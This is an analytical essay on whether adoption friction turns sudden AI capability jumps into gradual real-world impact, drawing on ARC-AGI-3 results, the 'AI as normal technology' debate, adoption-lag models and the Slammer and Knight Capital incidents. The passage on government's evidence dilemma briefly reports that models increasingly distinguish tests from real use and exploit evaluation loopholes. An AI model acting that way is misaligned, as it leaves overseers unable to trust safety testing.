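# Whether deployment friction turns sudden AI capability jumps into gradual real-world impact

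## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that developers train on large amounts of data and release to the public in new versions, nowadays every few months. Most versions are somewhat better than the last at most things, but occasionally one can do something its predecessors could hardly do at all. On the day it is released, no hospital has changed its procedures to use it and no tax office has bought it. How much the new ability affects the world, and how soon, depends on many things besides the model.

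The claim is that this interval protects people. Its proponents argue that even when AI abilities rise abruptly, their effects arrive gradually, because every user must first get past practical obstacles: connecting the model to existing systems, giving it access, changing rules and habits, paying for computing power and, in many trades, moving physical things. Some users take weeks to do this and others take years, so the effects spread out and people have time to notice problems and respond. Opponents reply that an AI system working entirely through computers can act as soon as it is running, and that a more capable system can remove many of the obstacles itself.

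### Terms

A capability jump is a large improvement from one model to the next in what AI can do on some class of tasks. The definition is limited to a class of tasks because a model can improve greatly at one kind of task and barely at another.

Deployment friction is anything that delays or prevents the real-world use of something a model can already do. Adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and a given user putting it to work. This lag varies between users, so one firm's may be an afternoon and its neighbour's six years. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, and it is the combined result of their individual lags.

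Friction can delay an impact, moving it later without changing its shape, or smooth it, spreading it over time. For example, if every bank in a country has to wait for one regulator's approval, and all of them switch on the same system the Monday after it comes, the shock is just as sudden as it would have been without the wait. The claim holds only if friction smooths the impact or people use the delay to prepare.

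An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. A software-only agent, such as a program that reads a company's email and pays its bills, acts through computers and networks and needs no physical step to have an effect. A model that designs a new drug doesn't qualify, because somebody still has to make the drug and give it to patients.

Five frictions come up again and again in the debate, and all of them have everyday versions:

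- Integration. A dental practice that wants an AI receptionist has to connect it to the appointment book and tidy up years of inconsistent patient records. What a user spends on connections, data, checking, permissions and changed work is the integration cost. One part of it, the verification cost, is the time and money needed to establish that the AI's output is right.
- Permissions. An AI assistant may be perfectly able to pay a firm's invoices and still have no bank login, much like a new bookkeeper in the first week.
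- Institutions. Pupils cannot use a model in an examination until the examination board changes its rules, and the board may meet twice a year.
- Inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. A subscriber who hits a usage limit at three in the afternoon has run into this one.
- Physical work. A model can draw up plans for a new kitchen in a minute. The plumber comes in three weeks.

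### How large a jump looks depends on the measure

The most dramatic recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for AI) from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best of the leading AI systems at the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

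Scores then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on 9 July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change", a plain statement from a testing body that capability jumped.

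A broader measure shows much steadier progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. But the largest single increase in the record over this period was about six points, from o1-mini to o1 in late 2024. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, the best score rose by just under 12 points in eleven months, or about 13 a year, and no new record beat the previous one by more than four points. These scores predate the launch of ARC-AGI-3, so they don't include the models that later made sudden large gains on its puzzles.

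Both measures can be right. ARC Prize noticed "a more binary-like pattern" in how leading models play. Once a model grasps the mechanics of a game, it generally needs about as few moves as a person does. A modest improvement in working out rules can therefore raise a game's score from near zero to near perfect, and if many games sit near the same threshold, their scores rise together. An index built from many tests averages out these jumps, so it shows the general pace of progress well but can stay steady even when a particular ability, including a dangerous one, has jumped.

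Some of the apparent jump also comes from the software around the model. To play the game, a model needs a harness, which is software that sends it each frame and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* fairly objects that the gap between the two scores comes from the harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% therefore means comparing two setups as well as two models.

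In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already shown how much the setup could matter. It described a rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3%. That would be a fivefold rise from 7.8%, but OpenAI speaks of a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. On the definitions above, this was a fall in integration friction rather than a capability jump, because the model stayed the same. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as legitimate where every customer who builds on the model can use them. Friction had hidden much of what the model could do, but changing two settings removed it, so the example doesn't clearly support either side.

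The same caution applies to the newest scores. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, in line with that model's Provider Adapter result, so the November scores are most likely comparable to that result and not to the series that ran from 0.50% to 62.7%. Either way, the test cannot show further jumps now that several models score close to 100%.

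A jump on puzzles may not carry over to other work. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that the company trained for that style of problem, though it gives no evidence that Anthropic used the actual tasks. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize cautions that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed goals.

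Gains are smaller on tests closer to office work. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, and by 6.2 points on an internal test built from projects in consulting, finance and design. On Agents' Last Exam, it cost less than a third as much as the older model. A five-point gain is not a jump, but such a large drop in cost within eleven weeks may matter more to users, since cost is one of the frictions that keep an existing ability out of use.

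### Three kinds of impact

People who argue about how fast AI will change the world often have different changes in mind. One is the average effect on the economy, which appears in national figures for output, productivity and employment. It depends on how many organisations use AI and how heavily, so organisations that are slow to adopt it hold the average down. Another is the effect within a single sector, since translation agencies or software firms could reorganise within a year while the national figures barely move. A third is the worst harm that a few users or agents can cause, which hardly depends on what everyone else is doing.

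For this kind of harm, the fastest user matters most, and the average adoption lag is almost no guide to how soon that user starts. Suppose 10,000 organisations could use a new ability, that their adoption lags average three years, and that any organisation still waiting is equally likely to start in any given week. After one year about 28% of them have started, so adoption looks reassuringly gradual. But the expected wait for the first is three years divided by 10,000, or under three hours. Real lags are less regular, and if every organisation faces a common minimum wait, for instance because the developer has not yet released the model, the first user waits too.

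Who that user is depends on how the developer deploys the model. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model inside its own company, often before release, so the first users are its staff and the agents they run. In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access to the model, or to its riskier abilities, before everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so the first user may be anyone with the hardware to run it.

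The frictions also slow some people more than others. A bank's approval process slows the bank but not a thief with a stolen password. Permissions and institutions probably account for much of the delay in ordinary firms, but they restrain mainly those who respect them, unless somebody enforces them by technical means. The need for physical work is harder to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, recounts that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Such a novice would still have to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. An attack on a computer network requires no such physical step, so testers measure how far AI agents get on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for the purpose.

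This impact matters most for catastrophic risk because one adopter can cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are. It is also the hardest for humans to oversee, because people need time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, agree on a response and carry it out. Slow growth in the economic figures gives them that time only if the harm develops equally slowly.

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They add that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If testers miss a dangerous ability, people will discover it in use, and friction must then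 delay the first serious harm until after the first clear warning.

### The main positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues against relying on such delays because he expects more capable systems to make their own integration easier. A middle position is that effects will come quickly in domains where software can do the whole job and slowly in those where laboratories, factories or building sites limit the speed of the work.

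In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, accepts that Astra looks like a genuine advance, but he asks how robust its new abilities are and expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks. On that view, part of what looks like friction is missing capability, because firms hold back when the model cannot yet do the work reliably. Friction and missing capability both predict slow adoption today, but they predict quite different things after the next model. If the model was the obstacle, many firms that had held back could start using a better one at once.

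Both sides can cite evidence from adoption so far. Bengio and colleagues find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures count anyone who uses AI, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a company that has given an agent access to its servers.

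## Theory: when adoption delays smooth a jump and when they only postpone it

Opening a chatbot takes a minute, but rebuilding a company's work around AI can take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual effects rests on the steps in between. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion may also require changes to organisations, laws and norms. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with programming. Language models come first, then an AI code editor, then individuals who make simple apps with it, and finally "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made to fit each user.

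### The speed limits

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Researchers developing new methods tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and inadequate hardware can hold them back, as it once held back work on neural networks. Narayanan and Kapoor rely little on these limits because they think their argument holds however fast methods improve.

Turning a method into a dependable product is slower because developers need experience of real conditions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data. This took over two decades because developers could only expand road trials gradually for safety reasons. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may also have to repeat the loop in every sector and sometimes in every firm.

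Then people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Organisations and institutions take even longer to change, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades.

The limits are tightest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning in which decisions about people depend on predictions about their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics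 for sepsis, so during testing the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce this kind of caution by law.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a sudden gain in methods is possible but a sudden economic transformation is implausible. Products and users have to develop together, and this happens at different speeds in different sectors. The evidence for their conclusion is strongest for hospitals, courts and insurers, which buy systems through a formal process and are accountable for the results. There is much less evidence about people who can start using a model without asking permission.

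The authors' newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, later restated the thesis. It argues that a long causal chain connects a rise in capability to its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to influence the outcome, so the speed of capability growth matters less than people fear.

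### Objections and replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project (which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress), objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training sessions, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan with only a phone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. On this account, general-purpose AI bypasses institutional delays because individuals can fit it into their own work, often against company policy.

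The group also considers who adopts AI more important than how many do. In its scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and know their own models well, so the usual causes of delay hardly apply to them, and the group expects very capable systems to help reduce bureaucratic delays elsewhere. None of this requires a sudden break in the trend, and the group points out that continuous change can still be dangerously steep.

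Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The claim that most doctors use AI includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. On red tape, they argue that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

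The two figures for doctors come from surveys that asked different questions, and neither shows how often a chatbot's answer changed a patient's treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the average effect on medicine, because a doctor who uses AI to check one treatment plan a week has adopted it without changing much.

Their restatement is less reassuring about harm that a single user can cause. It places risks at deployment, but elsewhere in the article they write that new general-purpose abilities are now deployed instantly and that diffusion is the slow part. Such harm can therefore begin on the day of release.

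In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* largely accepted this point. It replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had agreed with the argument about jobs but not with the one about dangers such as cyberattacks, that only the argument about jobs relies on slow diffusion. An attacker can do harm without any slow organisational change. The argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between offence and defence (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability) and on resilience (society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover).

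That answer means the argument can no longer rely on friction where it would matter most for safety. It also leaves defenders with a problem, because schools, hospitals and power companies have to adopt better defences through the same budgets and approval processes that slow their other purchases. The paper itself doubts that the US government is good at the coordination this requires. Friction makes the danger worse if attackers adopt new capabilities in days and defenders take years.

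Steve Newman raises a different objection in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed a draft of his piece. He notes that firms had to reorganise their work to suit earlier technologies, but AI might adapt to work as it is already organised. Nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries might also outcompete cautious ones. Average adoption would then speed up as customers left cautious firms, even if those firms moved no faster. In Newman's summary, the argument predicts that AI will not soon become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. It also relies on people choosing to resist the temptation to remove humans from supervision, which is advice that protects them only if they follow it.

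### A model of adoption lags

A simple model shows what delays can do to a jump. Let C(t) be the capability available at time t, and let f(s) be the distribution of adoption lags, with each user weighted by their share of the potential impact. The impact at time t is then

I(t) = ∫ C(t − s) f(s) ds

where the integral covers every lag s from zero upwards. Users who are three years behind contribute what AI could do three years ago, and the formula adds up the contributions of all such groups.

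After a single jump, impact at any moment therefore equals the size of the jump multiplied by the share of users, weighted in the same way, whose lag has ended. If every user has the same lag, as with the banks waiting for one regulator, the full impact arrives all at once when that lag ends.

A long average lag therefore does not guarantee a gradual impact, because the smoothing comes from the spread of the lags. If all lags fall within a month of five years, the entire impact arrives within two months. If the lags are instead spread evenly between zero and four years, the average is only two years, but about 2% of the impact arrives each month.

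An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a total can be. Software-only agents account for 5% of a jump's potential impact and have a mean lag of one week. Offices account for 35%, with a mean lag of two years, and regulated or physical work accounts for the remaining 60%, with a mean lag of eight years. The lags are exponential, as in the earlier example of 10,000 organisations, so the share of a group that has adopted by time t is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the group's mean lag.

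| Time since the jump | Software-only agents (maximum 5) | Offices (maximum 35) | Regulated or physical work (maximum 60) | Total, % of potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| One month | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| One year | 5.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 25.8 |
| Five years | 5.0 | 32.1 | 27.9 | 65.0 |
| Ten years | 5.0 | 34.8 | 42.8 | 82.6 |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.)

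About 7% of the impact has arrived after one month, 26% after one year and 65% after five. An economist who tracks only the total sees it still rising after a decade. But software-only agents supply about 70% of the first month's total, and their own part is 99% complete by the end of that month. The weighted average lag is five and a half years. Applying this average to every user would predict only 1.5% of the impact in the first month, less than a quarter of the true figure.

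The same numbers also give the share of the impact that arrives before people can respond. Suppose people need three months after the first sign of trouble to respond effectively, and that sign comes as soon as adoption begins. By the time they respond, about 3% of the impact has arrived in regulated and physical work, about 12% in offices, and practically all of it for software-only agents.

A rule that delayed all users by three months would move every row of the table three months later, and software-only agents would still go from nothing to 99% in a month.

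Exponential lags make adoption fastest on the first day, which is unrealistic for most offices. People often wait to see how others get on, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Economists commonly describe this S-shape with a logistic curve. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a model of how rapid AI adoption could cause a recession, writes the share of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated as

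d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where D is the ceiling that adoption eventually approaches, κ is its speed and t₀ is the moment when it reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/κ years, so it lasts over four years if κ is 1 and about two if κ is 2.2. A slow start in offices would give software-only agents an even larger share of the first month's impact. A more realistic curve for the slow groups therefore does nothing to soften the fast part of the jump.

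Some friction is permanent and limits how much impact AI ever has. At the midpoint of Chen's assumptions, AI could eventually do 60% of tasks, and firms would adopt it for 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. Firms would never use AI for the other 12% of tasks it could do.

### Bottlenecks

Friction can also shrink a jump by leaving part of a job as slow as before. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster.

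If a report needs eight days of drafting and two days of waiting for approval, a model that drafts ten times faster cuts the total from 10 days to 2.8, making the whole job only 3.6 times faster. A second tenfold speedup in drafting cuts the total to 2.08 days, which saves less than one more day. However fast the drafting becomes, the report still takes at least the two days needed for approval, so the whole job can never become more than five times faster than it was originally.

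Narayanan and Kapoor report a similar pattern in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a workflow that were unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already achieved much of the possible gain there. Regulation and other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks in place.

But a bottleneck can also hide a jump that has already happened. Suppose the firm drops its approval step once drafting is a hundred times faster than it was originally. The time needed falls from 2.08 days to 0.08 days, a 26-fold speedup without any change in the model.

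Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but in an economy, a shortage raises the reward for relieving it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyzes the long-run consequences by dividing work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so for the economy to keep growing, either the amount of this work or its value must increase without limit. Possible examples are energy production, logistics and science. Accessory work can stay limited without holding back growth or becoming ever more valuable. This may be true of the arts, fine dining and perhaps customer support.

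In the model, the amount of each kind of work done is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every kind of work, so AI can eventually do all of it, and that computing power grows without limit. Computers therefore eventually do all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people did one essential task, the number of workers would limit its output while everything else expanded. The task's value would then keep rising until automating it was worthwhile, even if that took a great deal of computing power.

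On this view, a bottleneck slows growth only until somebody decides that removing it is worth the cost. The theory describes an economy as time goes to infinity, so its results don't predict when that will happen and are compatible with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The theory also treats every obstacle as a matter of cost. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up even for a therapist's human touch, but if a law requires a human signature, no amount of computing power will meet that requirement, and somebody has to change the law.

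"Accessory" describes only how important work is for growth. If software agents took over customer support within a month, national output might hardly change even as call-centre workers lost their jobs. A cyberattack on a hospital could also do serious harm without affecting anything that limits long-run growth.

### When jumps overlap

Developers release new models far more often than the slower groups in the worked example could adopt them. In the lag model, the effects of overlapping jumps add up. If an equally large jump came every year and the lags stayed the same, after several decades society would absorb one jump's worth of impact a year, matching the rate of arrival. Between five and six jumps' worth of ability would be available but unused.

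Friction would then have postponed the impact by five and a half years on average and smoothed most of it, but it would not have reduced the amount of change institutions face each year. The software-only 5% of every jump would not be smoothed, because it would still arrive within about a month.

This calculation assumes that users wait out their full lag again for each new model. Chen's model, by contrast, multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks for which firms have adopted it, so an improvement in AI immediately benefits everyone who is already connected. In the worked example, 63% of offices have adopted AI two years after the first jump. If a second jump came then, 63% of it would reach offices on the first day if they could use the new model through their existing connections, but none of it would if they had to wait out the lag again.

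Real firms probably fall between these cases. A firm that already uses an AI system to summarise contracts can perhaps switch to a better model by changing a setting. If the new model can also negotiate contracts, the firm needs new permissions and checks before it will allow that, which brings back some of the delay. But the firm already has the connections, trained staff and approved suppliers that took time to set up for the first jump, so friction may protect people less from the second jump than from the first.

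A further risk is that the unused ability can come into use suddenly if a shared obstacle disappears, for example because a regulator changes a rule or more capable models make integration much cheaper.

### The lags are assumptions

The worked example uses invented numbers, and some of its results change greatly with them. If software-only agents accounted for 1% of the potential impact instead of 5%, about 3% of the total would arrive in the first month, roughly a third of it from the agents. If they accounted for 20%, about 21% would arrive in that month. The share of the agents' own impact that arrives in the first month depends only on their lag. It is 99% with the example's one-week lag and would be 15% with a mean lag of six months.

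Researchers cannot yet measure the missing numbers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nobody can have observed an eight-year lag in the adoption of systems like it. Researchers can currently measure lags only for users who have already adopted, and the average of those lags is too short. Counting everyone who has not adopted as delayed by friction can overstate the delay friction causes, since some of them are waiting for a model that does the job reliably.

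Expert estimates of the adoption lag are unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguish technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires economic deployment, was 2116. The 69-year gap could be read as an adoption lag, but the corresponding gap was 104 years in a survey one year earlier, and question wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

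The model also leaves out how users influence one another. A thousand firms may start in the same quarter after seeing one competitor succeed, which would turn a smooth curve back into a step. The model also adds up impacts as if each user contributed a fixed amount, although one intrusion into a power grid could do more damage than thousands of minor frauds.

Finally, a gradual impact gives people time to respond only if they can see it. Chen notes that firms may first respond to AI by not creating new jobs. Jobs that were never created can't be counted the way redundancies can, so the change could be well under way before it appears in the usual employment figures.

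## History: slow adoption of machines, fast spread of software

Older technologies have a much longer record than AI. Some machines took decades to change how people worked, but some programs did great damage in less than an hour.

### Electric motors and the factory

In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". By his measures, electrification was not half complete until roughly two decades later.

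Expensive power explains part of the delay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that adoption accelerated only after 1914–1917, when electricity became much cheaper in real terms and large power stations overtook factories' own generators. Political changes helped by freeing utilities from town-by-town regulation and drawing investment into regional networks. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

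The factories were the larger obstacle. Steam and water power had reached the machines through heavy rotating shafts and belts, and owners had little reason to scrap plants that still worked. Many added electric motors to the old equipment, with each motor turning a length of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings, with machines arranged in the order that materials moved between them. Managers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the whole plant.

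For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and 13 of the 14 main industry groups sped up. David and Wright attribute this to more than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' inflation-adjusted hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This made labour-saving changes more attractive just as the new factories made them easier, so the episode doesn't show how long the technology alone would have taken to raise productivity.

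Adoption was gradual, but much of the effect on productivity came within one decade and across nearly all of manufacturing. The gains depended on redesigned factories as well as on the number of motors, so friction delayed them more than it smoothed them. Anyone who judged the technology by its results in 1915 would have badly underestimated its later effect. Still, a ten-year surge gives governments and workers far more time to respond than a one-month shock.

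### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the broadest historical estimate, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the paper's 2008 working version, the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%.

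Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, and this acceleration began long before computers or modern globalisation. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy technologies, in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. It also found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

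Comin and Hobijn estimate how long a technology takes to come into use in a country, not how long a typical firm there takes to adopt it. They use an economic model to infer the lag from the shape of each country's usage curve, and they obtained precise and plausible estimates for two thirds of the country-technology pairs with enough data. Their 45-year average includes nineteenth-century inventions and very poor countries, so it is a poor guide to how long AI will take. Chatbots reached much of the world within months, so for AI this lag has largely passed. How intensively people will use AI is still uncertain, and the decline in adoption lags is little help in predicting it.

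### Generative AI against the personal computer and the internet

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, initially spread faster than the internet or the personal computer (PC). Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of American adults used generative AI in less than two years. By comparison, 20% used the internet after two years, and 20% used a PC after three, the earliest point researchers could measure.

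*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the newest edition of the survey behind that comparison, estimates that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. It finds that adoption at work was faster than for the PC, and that overall adoption was ahead of both the PC and the internet by a wider margin. An earlier edition found that adoption at work had only matched the PC's pace, so the conclusion for workplaces is less settled than the one for general use.

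The comparison also favors AI because, as The Decoder points out, PCs and the internet cost more and needed more infrastructure. An office worker in the early 1980s usually needed an employer to buy the computer, while someone curious about ChatGPT could try it for free on a device they already had. AI spread quickly partly because PCs and the internet were already widespread. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product, whereas Comin and Hobijn count from its invention, so comparing two years for AI with 45 years for older technologies would exaggerate the difference.

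People can also try a tool without changing much about how they work. In the same survey, 45% of adults used generative AI, but 27% of workers had used it for work in the previous week and 10% used it every workday. AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours. Workers reported time savings equal to 1.4% of total hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. If all the savings went to the weekly users and they worked average hours, each would have saved about two hours a week.

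These are workers' own estimates, and the wide range for assisted hours makes them hard to check. If AI assisted 7% of work hours, each of those hours would have replaced 1.2 hours of ordinary work, which is believable. If it assisted 1%, each would have replaced 2.4 hours. Neither figure shows whether employers had changed anyone's job, removed an approval step or planned a project around the tool. An employee who drafts the same weekly report a little faster is like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft. The survey dates from late 2024, so it describes only the start of adoption.

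### The Slammer worm

Some software spreads without anyone choosing to adopt it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and the Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Slammer Worm Dissection* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which is a minimum because errors in the worm's code hid some of them from the researchers' monitors.

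Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software. Its 376-byte program fitted into a single packet, so an infected computer could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for a reply from each address, and its infected population doubled every 37 minutes. Slammer's doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). At that rate, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks. Until then, infections followed the kind of logistic curve that economists use for adoption, but over minutes rather than years.

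The Slammer worm carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic alone contributed to cancelled flights, cash machine outages and the failure of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began to block the traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every computer it could.

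People had time to prepare, though. A security researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, about six months before the attack, and Microsoft had released a patch before the public learned of the flaw. Tens of thousands of machines still lacked the patch when the attack came. The six months delayed the impact but did not make it gradual.

### Knight Capital's trading program

Nine years later, a mistake at a single firm, Knight Capital, had a similar but smaller effect. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

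To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange trading programme starting on 1 August 2012, Knight began installing new code on 27 July, in stages, on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still contained an order-sending function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so eligible orders activated it on 1 August. Knight had also moved the counter that used to stop the function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders without limit.

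In about 45 minutes, the fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The fault also affected other investors, as prices moved by over 10% in 37 stocks where Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

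Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that pointed to the error, but staff did not usually read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up, but the monitoring tool depended on people watching it and could not stop new orders. Then the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

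Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when another part of the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after trading on leftover test data. Knight had more than nine months to respond to this small accident, but it fixed that system without asking whether its others could also send faulty orders. The SEC criticised it for correcting only the exact problem that had occurred.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

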